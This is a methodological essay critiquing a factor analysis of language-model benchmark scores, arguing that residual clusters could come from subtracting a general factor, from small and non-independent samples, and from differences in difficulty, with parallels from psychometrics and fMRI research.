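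An invented example in his monograph has ten students and four measures, each with a mean of 50. All ten students scored 50 on one measure, but after centring it varied more than any other, entirely because the students' scores on the other measures differed. On another measure, one student led a second by 58 to 50 before centring but trailed by 23.5 to 29.2 afterwards, because the first student had done even better on two of the other measures and the second had done worse on them. Comparing the remainders of two language models can mislead in the same way.

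Real questionnaires produced more negative correlations than positive ones, as expected. Clemans found that 11 to 13 of the 15 correlations were negative in each of three data sets from the Study of Values, a questionnaire with six scales. For a larger questionnaire with 105 correlations, he correctly predicted from the number of scales and the spread of the correlations that 68 would be negative.

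Many ipsative scores come from forced-choice questionnaires, in which people rank statements such as "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail" by how well they apply. Each ranking adds the same number of points to a person's total, so nobody can score high on every scale. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) explains that if a test has three scales of equal variance, they will correlate at −0.5 on average, regardless of how the underlying traits are related. It also warns that principal component analysis of such scores produces artificial components with two opposed ends.

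Baron's *Strengths and Limitations of Ipsative Measurement* (1996) partly defends ipsative data. With around 30 weakly correlated scales, such data gave robust results in reliability analyses, which measure how consistent a scale is. The forced average correlation with that many scales is only about −0.03, which leaves plenty of room for genuine correlations of either sign. But Baron did not find the results robust under factor analysis, and considered standard methods inappropriate when scales are few or have strong positive correlations. Both conditions apply to five benchmarks whose first component captures 90% of the variance.

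Brown and Maydeu-Olivares attribute the problem to how forced-choice questions are scored, and consider the questions themselves sound if well designed. They recover absolute scores by fitting a statistical model of how people choose between statements. Benchmark analysts have an easier task because they start with absolute scores and can always return to them.

A related rule applies to individual test questions. To check whether a questionnaire measures a single trait, test developers fit a one-trait model and correlate what is left over, the residuals, for each pair of questions. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes the psychometrician Yen as saying that these correlations should be about −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* questions if one trait is enough. Test developers should therefore compare each residual correlation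 with the average residual correlation, which is clearly below zero for a short test.

### The dispute over anticorrelated brain networks

Neuroscientists have argued over the same subtraction at a much larger scale. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers correlate the voxels' signals over time to see which regions are active together. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect the signal across the whole brain. Many researchers therefore average the signal over all voxels and regress this global signal out of each one before computing the correlations. A voxel corresponds to a benchmark, a moment in time to a model, and the global signal to the general factor.

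An influential 2005 study by Michael Fox and colleagues reported that the resting brain has two opposed networks. The default mode network is more active at rest, and the task-positive network is more active when a person concentrates. The study had removed the global signal. In 2009 Murphy, Birn and colleagues proved in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that this step makes the voxels' remaining signals sum to zero at every moment. They concluded that any voxel's correlations with all the others must sum to zero or less, so some will be negative whichever voxel a researcher starts from. The proof guarantees this for covariances, but it holds only approximately for correlations if the voxels differ in variance. The same qualification applies to the −0.25 for benchmarks.

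Murphy and colleagues also simulated brain signals that all followed the same wave with slightly different timing. Removing the signals' average by regression made some of their correlations negative. The researchers judged that this regression was the most likely cause of the opposed networks in real data.

In *The Global Signal and Observed Anticorrelated Resting State Brain Networks*, Fox and colleagues accepted the mathematics but argued that the subtraction could not explain where in the brain the negative correlations appeared or why they were consistent from person to person. Some were present even before the subtraction. *Anticorrelations in resting state networks without global signal regression* later provided further evidence that the negative correlations do not depend on the subtraction.

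In another reply, *A Randomized Global Signal Regression Method for Resting State Functional Connectivity Studies* (2010), He, Rack-Gomer and Liu calculated the global signal from a random sample of voxels outside the two regions they were comparing. This removes the mathematical requirement that the regions' correlations balance. They compared one region from each network in scans of 17 young adults. One person's correlation was +0.31 without correction and −0.39 with the ordinary global signal. It stayed negative with random samples as small as 0.1% of the available voxels. Most of the 17 people had negative correlations after correction with either version of the global signal, but only a few did without correction.

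Across all 17 people, leaving the two regions out of the global signal changed the correlations by only 0.03 on average. He and colleagues explain that the difference is proportional to the share of the brain that the two regions occupy, which was about 1%. Two benchmarks out of five make up 40% of the set, so leaving them out of the general score would change the result far more. The brain study is also limited because most of each network lies outside the small region that represents it, so the networks can still influence a global signal that omits the two regions.

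Kevin Murphy and Fox had been on opposite sides but eventually wrote a joint paper, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (2017). They agree that the subtraction forces the values to average zero within each person, but does not determine where the negative values appear or whether they recur across a group. They compare the choice of method to studying ripples on a windy pond, where the common movement shows the direction of the wind but has to be removed to find where a pebble fell. The more recent *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model predicts emergence and structure* describes a network model of the mouse brain intended to explain why particular regions become anticorrelated once the global signal is removed.

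The benchmark clusters have much less support of this kind. Fox and colleagues found a pattern that recurred across people, whereas Krakauer's reasoning cluster nearly vanished between his two periods. The opposition between GSM8K and GPQA did recur, so it is more likely to be real.

Even comparisons of which pairs are closest need some caution. In *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) found that removing the global signal changed the rank order of the correlations and reversed some differences between people with autism and a matched control group. In the invented matrix, the order stays the same because all loadings and residual variances are equal. Krakauer's loadings are nearly equal, but his residual variances are not, so some benchmark pairs could change places.

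### Methods that avoid the forced values

One alternative is to fit the one-factor model, which sets unique variance aside, and subtract the correlations it predicts. For the five benchmarks with no group factors that correlate at 0.875, the model estimates a shared variance of 0.875 and leaves residual correlations of exactly zero. The negative bias returns if the analyst instead estimates each language model's general score from the same benchmarks and subtracts that score, which is why Yen's rule is needed.

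A one-factor model can still leave negative residuals if the data do contain groups. The best least-squares fit to the invented matrix predicts a correlation of 0.73 for every pair, so the two pairs at 0.9 have positive residuals and the other four have negative ones. Dividing the residuals by the unique variance gives residual correlations of about +0.6 for the first two pairs and between −0.1 and −0.5 for the other four. The negative values still mean only that those pairs correlate less than average. A model with a general factor that contributes 0.65 to every correlation and group factors that add 0.25 to each of the two pairs at 0.9 comes within 0.05 of all six correlations, without any trade-off between the groups.

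A second option is to adapt the method of He and colleagues and calculate the general score without the two benchmarks being compared. For GSM8K and GPQA, the score would come from MMLU, HumanEval and MATH. This doesn't force negative correlations, but it biases them upward when there are few benchmarks. Three tests measure the general factor imperfectly, so some general ability is left in both residuals and makes them correlate. For the five benchmarks with no group factors, all ten residual correlations would be +0.24, compared with −0.25 under the first method and a correct value of zero. With forty benchmarks, both biases shrink to about 0.03.

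The choice of remaining tests also affects the residual correlation. A general score for comparing MATH with GPQA would come from GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU, two of which belong to the opposite cluster. That score would leave out much of what the reasoning tests share, so the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA would look larger than it should.

An outside measure of general progress avoids both problems with the scores. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an obvious candidate. An analyst could regress each benchmark on compute and correlate the remainders, which need not cancel because compute is not derived from the benchmarks. But the data are hard to get. Krakauer's matrix does not include compute, and it gives the number of parameters, a rough measure of model size, for only 13 of its 39 models.

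### What happens when only the time trend is removed

Krakauer ran one analysis of this type by detrending the scores, which means subtracting from each score the part that the model's release date predicts. For the 19 models with complete scores, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date. The lines accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance. He then correlated the models' distances above or below these lines.

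| Pair | After subtracting the first component | After detrending |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 | +0.90 |
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 | +0.86 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | +0.47 |

All ten detrended correlations are positive, including those of the supposedly isolated MMLU, and they average 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before detrending, but he reports that figure for his set of eight benchmarks. For the five used here, the first component explains 90% of the variance and has nearly equal loadings, which implies an average of about 0.87 before detrending. The six correlations in his four-benchmark set, which covers 22 models, also stay positive after detrending.

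After detrending, the two clusters still show in the relative sizes of the correlations. GSM8K and HumanEval have the highest detrended correlation, and GSM8K and GPQA have the lowest. Krakauer takes this as confirmation of his groups, which is reasonable as far as the ordering goes, but the confirmation isn't independent because both results come from the same scores for the same 19 models.

The signs of the correlations are harder to reconcile with his claim that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Models that scored above the trend on GSM8K also tended to score above it on GPQA, whereas a simple trade-off would make them score below it.

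Detrending does not rule out a weaker trade-off. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and quality, and release dates do not capture those differences. The first component still accounts for 77% of the detrended variance, so much of the variation in general ability remains and could hide a small trade-off from specialization. Subtracting that component from the detrended scores would not reveal the trade-off, because the subtraction itself would again force some correlations below zero.

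## What samples of seven to nineteen models can establish

Krakauer's two clusters come from the residuals of 19 models, and his account of how they changed comes from seven models in each period. A correlation from so few models can be far from the value a larger sample would give. Krakauer publishes no confidence intervals for his residual correlations and doesn't test them for significance. The intervals, standard errors and probabilities below are new calculations from his published figures, unless a source is cited. They start from the assumption that the models are independent of one another, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

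### The margin of error of a correlation

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For an average, the interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. Correlations need more care because they cannot exceed 1, so the errors are lopsided. If the true correlation is 0.9, a small sample could easily give 0.6 but could never give 1.2. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this with a transformation that stretches the scale near its ends:

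*f* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

On the new scale the errors are nearly symmetrical, and the standard error is about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models, whatever the true correlation.

The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond is +0.59, which Fisher's z-transformation converts to 0.678. With 19 models, the standard error is 1/√(19 − 3), or 0.25, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49 in each direction, from 0.188 to 1.168. Converting those limits back gives correlations of 0.19 and 0.82, so the link between the two tests could be slight or very strong.

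With seven models the standard error doubles to 0.5. In the later period MATH and GPQA correlated at +0.13, but the interval around that value runs from −0.69 to 0.80, so it excludes very little.

| Pair (19 models) | Residual correlation | 95% interval | Standard errors from −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 | 0.19 to 0.82 | +3.7 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 | 0.10 to 0.79 | +3.4 |
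| MMLU and GSM8K | +0.01 | −0.45 to 0.46 | +1.1 |
| MMLU and GPQA Diamond | −0.15 | −0.57 to 0.33 | +0.4 |
| MMLU and MATH | −0.35 | −0.69 to 0.12 | −0.4 |
| MMLU and HumanEval | −0.40 | −0.72 to 0.07 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.68 | −0.87 to −0.33 | −2.3 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | −0.92 to −0.54 | −3.4 |

The last column measures distance from −0.25, the baseline for five benchmarks that share only a general factor. Both pairs inside Krakauer's clusters are more than three standard errors above it. For a pair chosen in advance, that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. He had ten pairs to choose from, but the probabilities stay below 1% even when multiplied by ten. If the 19 models count as 19 independent observations, something besides the general factor and noise connects the tests in each pair.

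The evidence that MMLU is an isolated benchmark is weaker. Its four residual correlations are all within about one standard error of −0.25, as expected for a test that belongs to no group. But the interval for MMLU and GSM8K reaches 0.46, so a moderate link between them is also possible. It would take about 120 independent models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a residual correlation of zero from one of −0.25.

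Fisher's formula is only approximate for remainders. Subtracting a general factor uses up some of the information in the sample, so the usual correction for a partial correlation replaces *n* − 3 with *n* − 4. This barely changes the intervals for 19 models, but it raises the standard error for seven models from 0.50 to 0.58. The baseline is also approximate, but for the two pairs inside the clusters it could be off by only about 0.1, too little to matter.

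### Do the two periods agree?

Krakauer's main evidence for stability is that four of the six pairs in his four-benchmark analysis kept the same sign from one period to the next. He takes this to mean that the trade-offs are "a genuine feature of the model population".

The four stable pairs were negative in both periods. The other two were each negative once, so an average of five of the six pairs were negative in each period. If each sign were random with a 5/6 chance of being negative, a given pair would have the same sign in both periods with probability (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 0.72, and six pairs would produce 4.3 matches on average. Krakauer found four, which was the minimum possible because there were only two positive values across both periods and each could prevent at most one match.

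The signs match better in his five-benchmark analysis, though he doesn't count the matches. Two pairs were positive in the earlier period, and both were among the four that were positive in the later one. Eight of the ten signs therefore match, the most possible with these counts. If the positive signs were placed at random, 5.6 would match on average, and eight would match about 13% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for the clusters, but one of the matching values is the +0.13 between MATH and GPQA, whose sign is very uncertain.

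The large drop in that correlation, from +0.92 to +0.13, may be due to chance. On Fisher's scale the values are 1.59 and 0.13. The standard error of a difference between two samples of seven is √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71, so the drop is 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time for a single pair. With ten pairs, the probability that at least one would change this much is roughly one in three if the pairs are independent.

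The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA is the most stable feature of the comparison, moving only from −0.74 to −0.77. Yet each value is only about 1.5 standard errors below −0.25. Combined, they are 2.1 standard errors below it, a gap that would again arise by chance about 4% of the time, before allowing for the choice of the most striking of ten pairs. These 14 models also make up most of the full sample of 19, so the two periods do not independently test the −0.80 found there.

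### Parallel analysis

Krakauer's only formal test of the number of factors is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. Even unrelated columns of numbers correlate slightly by chance, and the first component captures these chance correlations, so an analyst needs to know how large a component can get without any real structure.

Krakauer answers this by randomly shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, independently of the other benchmarks. This preserves the scores but breaks any connection between benchmarks. He extracts the components of the shuffled table, repeats the process 10,000 times, and keeps a real component only if its variance (eigenvalue) exceeds the 95th percentile of its shuffled counterparts.

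The first component passes easily, with an eigenvalue of 4.50 for the 19 models against a threshold of 2.06. The second fails, with an eigenvalue of 0.35 against a threshold of 1.48. Its *p*-value is 1.0, meaning that practically every shuffled table had a larger second component than the real one.

The verdict is not strong evidence against group factors, because no second factor could have passed with a first eigenvalue of 4.50. The eigenvalues of five standardized benchmarks add up to 5, so the other four total 0.50 and the second can't exceed that. For the second to reach 1.48, the first would have had to be at most 3.52, or 70% of the variance.

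The same limit applies to nearly all of Krakauer's tests:

| Benchmarks and models | First eigenvalue | Left for all other components | Second eigenvalue | Threshold for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, 19 models | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.48 |
| Five, earlier period, 7 models | 4.57 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 1.79 |
| Five, later period, 7 models | 3.87 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 1.80 |
| Four, 22 models | 3.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
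| Four, earlier period, 8 models | 3.66 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.48 |
| Four, later period, 7 models | 3.21 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.51 |
| Six, 9 models | 3.73 | 2.27 | 1.49 | 1.92 |

Only the analysis with six benchmarks had any chance of showing a second factor. It didn't show one, since 65% of shuffled tables produced a larger second component than the real table did, but nine models are very few for six benchmarks. Detrending doesn't reveal a second factor either, because the first component still accounts for 77% of the variance (3.85 of 5), which leaves 1.15 for all the other components combined.

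Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call this weakness shadowing. Shuffling spreads the variance of a very large first factor into the simulated noise, which raises the threshold that every later factor must exceed. One of their examples is educational testing, where students' overall ability is commonly such a factor, and language model benchmarks are a more extreme case.

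The severity of shadowing depends on the data. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) used much larger matrices in its simulations. A variant of parallel analysis that flips signs at random found both factors in 61% of runs when the weaker factor had 22.5% of the stronger one's strength, and in 95% of runs when it had 25%. A small factor can exceed the detection threshold when there are hundreds of columns because the total variance is large, but five columns have too little total variance for that.

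### Tests that allow for the first factor

Because it is accepted that benchmarks share a general factor, the useful comparison for the second component is with data that have only a general factor. The underlying mistake is to compare it with data that have no factors. Braeken and van Assen (2017) point out in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* that such data are, in principle, a proper reference only for the first eigenvalue.

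Braeken and van Assen describe a method by Samuel Green and colleagues that does this directly. The analyst fits a one-factor model to the real scores, simulates many data sets from that model, and checks whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than most of the simulated ones. If it is, the analyst fits two factors and tests the third in the same way. Dobriban and Owen instead subtract the estimated first factor from the data before looking for another, a step they call deflation. In *Selecting the number of principal components*, Choi, Taylor and Tibshirani (2014) derived exact tests for each further component, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

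Krakauer used none of these. Green's method would need the score matrix itself, but Braeken and van Assen's own rule needs only the eigenvalues. Their reference value for the *j*th of *J* components in a sample of *n* is

(*J* − sum of earlier eigenvalues) / (*J* − *j* + 1) × (1 + √(*J*/*n*))²

The fraction is the average variance per remaining component. The second part allows for the fact that, in a finite sample, chance makes some components larger than others. For the second component of five benchmarks and 19 models, the average is 0.50 / 4 = 0.125 and the allowance is 2.29, so the reference value is 0.29. Krakauer's 0.35 exceeds it. (The 6.6% share he reports for the same component works out at 0.33, which also exceeds it.)

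This narrowly reverses the result of parallel analysis, but the factor still fails Braeken and van Assen's full criterion, which also requires an eigenvalue of at least 1. They added that requirement partly to stop two closely related tests from passing as a factor. They follow others in regarding only factors with at least three variables as viable, and each of Krakauer's clusters has two. Without the requirement, the rule would keep 14 factors in their worked example, which has four real ones, given unlimited data, because any component with an eigenvalue above the average of those left would pass. They also tested the criterion on samples of 100 or more, so a narrow pass with 19 models is weak evidence at best.

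The example has 20 variables, five for each of four factors, and the factors correlate at 0.6. In a simulated sample of 200 people, parallel analysis kept one factor and the new criterion kept all four. Braeken and van Assen cite several earlier studies, including one by de Winter, Dodou and Wieringa (2009), that also found parallel analysis does badly when factors are correlated and each has few variables, conditions that closely match those in benchmarks.

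Dobriban and Owen found that deflation made the estimated number of factors more variable, and they believe it kept too many factors in a set of human genetic data. They used a stricter threshold to address this. An analyst who switches to a more sensitive test for benchmarks should expect more false positives as well as more power.

### Models from the same family

Every calculation so far has treated each model as an independent observation. Krakauer acknowledges that models are not independent, but his tests do not adjust for this.

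Models in the same family share data, architecture or weights. Krakauer's 39 models include Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which Anthropic released together, and two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months apart. DeepSeek built R1 by further training the base version of V3. Developers also train small models on the output of larger ones (distillation), which can pass on the larger model's strengths and gaps. Models in a family also tend to share errors in their scores, because Krakauer took most scores from developers' own reports. If a company used a favorable prompt for GSM8K, the scores of all the models in that report would be higher.

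If a company's training data contain a lot of code and little graduate-level science, all its models may have positive remainders on HumanEval and negative ones on GPQA. One decision about data would produce this pattern in every model, so five such models would not be five independent confirmations of a trade-off between the tests.

The loss of information depends on how alike the siblings are. If each family has *m* models, and the remainders of two models from the same family correlate at ρ on each benchmark, the effective number of models for estimating a correlation is roughly

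*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ²)

The formula squares ρ because a correlation multiplies the remainders on two benchmarks, and models in a family must have similar remainders on both for the products to be similar. With 19 models in families of three, the sample is equivalent to about 13 independent models if ρ = 0.5 and about 10 if ρ = 0.7. Larger families reduce this number further.

The evidence for the clusters depends heavily on the effective sample size. After correction for testing ten pairs, the correlation between MATH and GPQA stays significant at the 5% level only if the effective sample is at least about 12. For GSM8K and HumanEval, the minimum is about 14. The second eigenvalue would drop below Braeken and van Assen's reference value at an effective sample somewhere between 11 and 13. Moderate similarity within families is therefore enough to make the best statistical evidence for the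 clusters inconclusive, though it doesn't show that they are accidents. Krakauer reports nothing from which to estimate ρ.

An analyst with the score matrix could estimate how much the correlations depend on which developers are included by resampling whole families of models. An ordinary bootstrap draws 19 models at random from the 19, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlations thousands of times to see how much they vary. When a model is left out of a draw, its siblings usually remain, so the correlations look more stable than they are. The analyst can avoid this by drawing developers instead and including all of a developer's models each time. Six or seven developers are too few for a precise interval, but leaving out one developer at a time would show whether MATH and GPQA still group together without, say, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Neither procedure can correct for the web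 text that nearly all developers use.

Overlap also affects the CUSUM test that Krakauer used to date the decline of the general factor. The test adds up how far successive values lie above or below their mean and looks for an unusually long drift. He applied it to the first component's share of variance as he added models one at a time, and found a change point in early 2024 with *p* = 0.004. But each value is computed from the same models as the previous one, plus one more, so the sequence drifts smoothly whatever the models are like, while the shuffled sequences he compared it with jump around. Krakauer mentions the overlap as a caveat, but it makes the *p*-value weak evidence that the factor structure changed.

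### The influence of a single model

Krakauer also checked how much each model affects the first component by leaving the model out, recalculating the component, and measuring the angle between the old and new loadings. An angle of zero means that leaving the model out did not change how the general factor weights the benchmarks.

On four benchmarks, leaving out one model turned the component by an average of 0.08 degrees and a maximum of 0.19. Adding GPQA raised the average to 1.9 degrees. With GPQA included, leaving out DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 5.58 degrees, GPT-4 by 3.35, DeepSeek R1 by 3.16 and Claude 3 Opus by 0.28.

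A 5.6-degree turn in the general factor hardly affects the general scores, because the old and new loadings still have a cosine of 0.995. It affects the remainders more, because the general factor has nine times the variance of everything else combined, so a slight error in its direction leaves a noticeable amount behind. For the 19 models, subtracting a component that is off by 5.6 degrees would leave 4.50 × sin²(5.6°), or about 0.04, of general variance among the remainders. The fourth component has a variance of 0.05. Krakauer reports the angles but not the ten residual correlations without DeepSeek V3, which would be a more useful check on his clusters.

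He also draws a larger conclusion from DeepSeek V3. Adding it to his expanding sample turns the component by 6.4 degrees, which he calls his "most consequential result" and takes as a sign that reasoning chains and tools changed what general ability means. The pattern of influence doesn't fit that explanation very well. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has more influence than the reasoning model R1, and o1-preview, another reasoning model in the sample, is not among the three models with an influence above three degrees. An unusual score, or a difference in how DeepSeek ran one of the tests, could produce the same turn.

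Each model has a larger effect on the correlations when the periods are analyzed separately. If six models' remainders on two tests are uncorrelated, adding a seventh that lies three standard deviations above the others' average on both tests raises the correlation from zero to 0.56. The correlation of +0.92 between MATH and GPQA in the earlier period is based on seven models, including GPT-4, and Krakauer doesn't say what it would be without GPT-4.

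### Four models on four benchmarks

Krakauer's suggestion that reasoning models introduced a second dimension rests on the four models in his last period. He reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for them on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH. This exceeds the cut-off of 1 in Kaiser's rule, which keeps a component if it accounts for more variance than a single standardized test.

The reported second eigenvalue can't be right. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, and the first component takes 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for the other three. Krakauer's software seems to have divided by *n*, the number of models, in one step and by *n* − 1 in another, which inflates eigenvalues by a third when *n* is 4. The corrected second eigenvalue is 1.41. The same correction lowers the second eigenvalue of his earliest period, which has three models, from 1.24 to 0.83, below Kaiser's cut-off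 of 1.

An eigenvalue of 1.41, though above 1, is unremarkable with four models. Four points always fit into three dimensions, so at most three components can have any variance, and their eigenvalues average 1.33. Braeken and van Assen note that Kaiser's rule fails in samples generally, because chance alone pushes about the first half of the eigenvalues above 1.

Four models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Fisher's formula gives a standard error of 1/√1, or 1, so a single correlation of 0.43, the average among benchmarks of this period, would have an interval from −0.91 to 0.98. The four models also aren't independent, because they include DeepSeek V3 and R1, which share a base. Krakauer himself notes that parallel analysis cannot handle so small a table.

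### How many models would be enough

Factor analysis can sometimes work with small samples. Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, studied a similar problem. Geneticists who compare inbred strains of animals often have fewer than 30 strains, sometimes fewer than ten, but each strain's score is quite precise because it is an average over many animals. A benchmark score is similarly an average over many questions.

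Preacher and MacCallum constructed populations with two or four known factors and drew 7,200 samples of 10, 20, 30 or 50 cases from them. The factors explained 80% to 90% of each variable's variance. Under those conditions, factor analysis usually recovered the factors well. Sample size mattered most, and recovery fell sharply below about 20 cases. The number of factors had the second-largest effect, and two were easier to recover than four.

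Krakauer's 19 models fall at the edge of that drop, and his benchmarks also share most of their variance. But this comparison overstates how reliable his group factors are. The smallest test battery in the simulations had ten variables, while he used five. Preacher and MacCallum also specified the number of factors in advance. Most importantly, the high shared variance in his data comes almost entirely from the general factor. The simulations therefore give some reason to trust the general factor's loadings, but much less reason to trust a component with a thirteenth of its variance.

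A stable estimate of a single correlation requires more cases than many researchers expect. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, tracked simulated correlations as the sample grew one person at a time, and recorded the sample size after which the estimate stayed within a band around the true value. For typical effects in personality research, that size was close to 250 people. In a real data set, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274.

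Estimates of strong correlations stabilize in smaller samples. When the true correlation was 0.6, it took 104 people to keep the estimate within 0.1 of that value with 80% confidence. Allowing a difference of 0.2 reduced the number to 25, which is still more than Krakauer's 19 models.

Schönbrodt and Perugini meant to define the band behind those figures on Fisher's scale, but a misplaced parenthesis in their code left it on the ordinary correlation scale, according to a correction in the code repository *corEvol*, by nicebread (Schönbrodt's username). On Fisher's scale, the narrow band requires about 260 people whatever the true correlation, and the wide band about 65. According to the correction, the ordinary scale is the better choice anyway, so the published table needs no change.

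Correcting correlations for measurement error further increases the required sample size. *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) put it at about 490 cases in typical research. Residual correlations between benchmarks would need this correction before being interpreted as links between abilities, since much of what remains after removing a general factor may be error. All of these simulations drew their cases independently, so for language models the required numbers refer to effective sample size. A few hundred models would be too few if most were variants of a few dozen.

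## How easy and hard benchmarks form clusters without separate abilities

GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics but fall in opposite clusters in Krakauer's data, as would be expected if the clusters reflect difficulty rather than subject. Models reached high scores on GSM8K and HumanEval, the easier tests, earlier than on MATH and GPQA Diamond. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), which estimated the properties of individual questions in 11 benchmarks, ranks GPQA Diamond among the tests with the most room left for stronger models and GSM8K among those with little. Krakauer himself describes his reasoning cluster partly by difficulty, as "multi-step reasoning at the difficulty frontier".

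Psychologists call this kind of apparent group a difficulty factor. It arises because tests differ in difficulty, and it can appear even when they all measure the same ability.

### Why easy and hard tests disagree

A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it can't keep rising in a straight line as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score rises roughly in proportion to its ability unless the test is much too hard or much too easy for it. With smooth transitions between these stages, the curve looks like a stretched S:

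score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others.

An easy test separates weak models from one another but gives all the strong ones nearly the same score, and a hard test does the reverse. Plotted against each other, the two sets of scores therefore follow a curve. Correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line, so it falls below 1 even if a single ability determines both scores and neither test has any measurement error.

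The upper bend can affect scores long before they reach a test's ceiling. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, and found that 49.7% of the questions had an average accuracy above 90%. These questions do little more than separate the weakest models from the rest.

Krakauer looked for the bend over time by fitting curves to the best score achieved so far on each benchmark. The best fits were S-shaped curves for MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, and straight lines for GSM8K and MATH. These fits are rough because each benchmark has only seven to ten points, and the HumanEval curve levels off at an impossible 104%. He treats saturation as a problem for comparing periods, but it could also have produced his clusters.

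### Six models with one ability

Suppose six models have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They take two identical easy tests with a difficulty of −1 and two identical hard tests with a difficulty of 2. All four tests have a slope of 1 and no measurement error.

| Ability | Score on each easy test | Score on each hard test |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 2% |
| −1 | 50% | 5% |
| 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% |
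| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |

The two weakest models are 23 points apart on the easy tests and 3 points apart on the hard ones. For the two strongest models, these gaps are reversed. Tests of the same difficulty correlate at 1, but an easy and a hard test correlate at only 0.84.

The first principal component has a loading of 0.5 on every test and captures 92% of the variance. The second captures the remaining 8%, with positive loadings on the easy tests and negative ones on the hard tests. For comparison, Krakauer's first two components capture 90% and 6.6%.

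Subtracting the first component lowers every correlation and every test's variance of 1 by 0.92. This leaves each test with a variance of 0.08, and the residual covariance is +0.08 within each pair and −0.08 between pairs. The residual correlations are therefore +1 within pairs and −1 between them. An analyst who saw only these correlations would report two perfectly opposed abilities, although the example has just one. Real tests also contain noise and skills specific to each test, which would make the correlations less extreme, like Krakauer's +0.59 and −0.80.

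From weakest to strongest, the models' scores on the second component are −0.66, +0.05, +0.61, +0.61, +0.05 and −0.66. The two middle models look like specialists in whatever the easy tests measure, and the weakest model, which scores 2% on the hard tests, looks just as specialized in hard problems as the strongest. If each model's second component is plotted against its first, a difficulty factor produces an arch, whereas a real specialization could appear at any level of general ability. Plotting Krakauer's 19 models this way would be a better check than looking at the loadings alone.

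### MMLU and the change between periods

MMLU's questions range from elementary arithmetic to professional law, and such a wide spread of difficulty gives a test a shallow slope. Difficulty can therefore explain why MMLU does not cluster with GSM8K and HumanEval, even though *Lost in Benchmarks?* counts it among the comparatively easy tests.

Suppose the example gains a fifth, broader test, with the same difficulty as the easy tests but half the slope. It correlates at 0.98 with the easy tests and 0.92 with the hard ones. It has the highest loading on the first component, 0.46, but a loading of only +0.15 on the second. Removing the first component leaves less than 1% of the broad test's variance, compared with 7% for the easy tests and 10% for the hard ones. A little noise could then hide its connection with either pair. MMLU likewise has the highest loading on Krakauer's first component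 and almost none on his second, so its isolation could come from its breadth rather than from a separate ability to recall facts.

Differences in difficulty could also explain why the reasoning cluster weakened. MATH scores rose nearly four times as fast as MMLU scores in Krakauer's data. As models improved, MATH would have moved from the lower bend of its curve to the steep part and then towards the top, while GPQA lagged behind. That should lower MATH's residual correlation with GPQA and raise its correlation with HumanEval, and both happened. GSM8K and GPQA, which are furthest apart in difficulty, stayed opposed throughout. But with so few models in each period, the changes could also be chance.

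Detrending doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty, because subtracting a straight line from a curved trend leaves the curve. If ability in the six-model example rose steadily with release date, the detrended scores on an easy and a hard test would correlate at −0.99. Krakauer's detrended correlations are all positive because models released at the same time differ greatly in general ability. But the lowest is between GSM8K and GPQA, and a difference in difficulty would also produce that result.

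### Difficulty factors in psychology

The same problem appeared in 1941 in a hearing test. The psychologist J. P. Guilford analyzed ten subtests in which people distinguished tones that differed by 30 cycles per second in the easiest subtest and half a cycle in the hardest. He found three factors. Loadings on the largest fell steadily as the subtests became harder, while another factor was strongest for differences of 2 to 5 cycles and the third for differences of 5 to 12. Guilford could not explain the factors but accepted that they were distinct abilities. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, finds it hard to believe that people have three separate abilities within such a narrow range.

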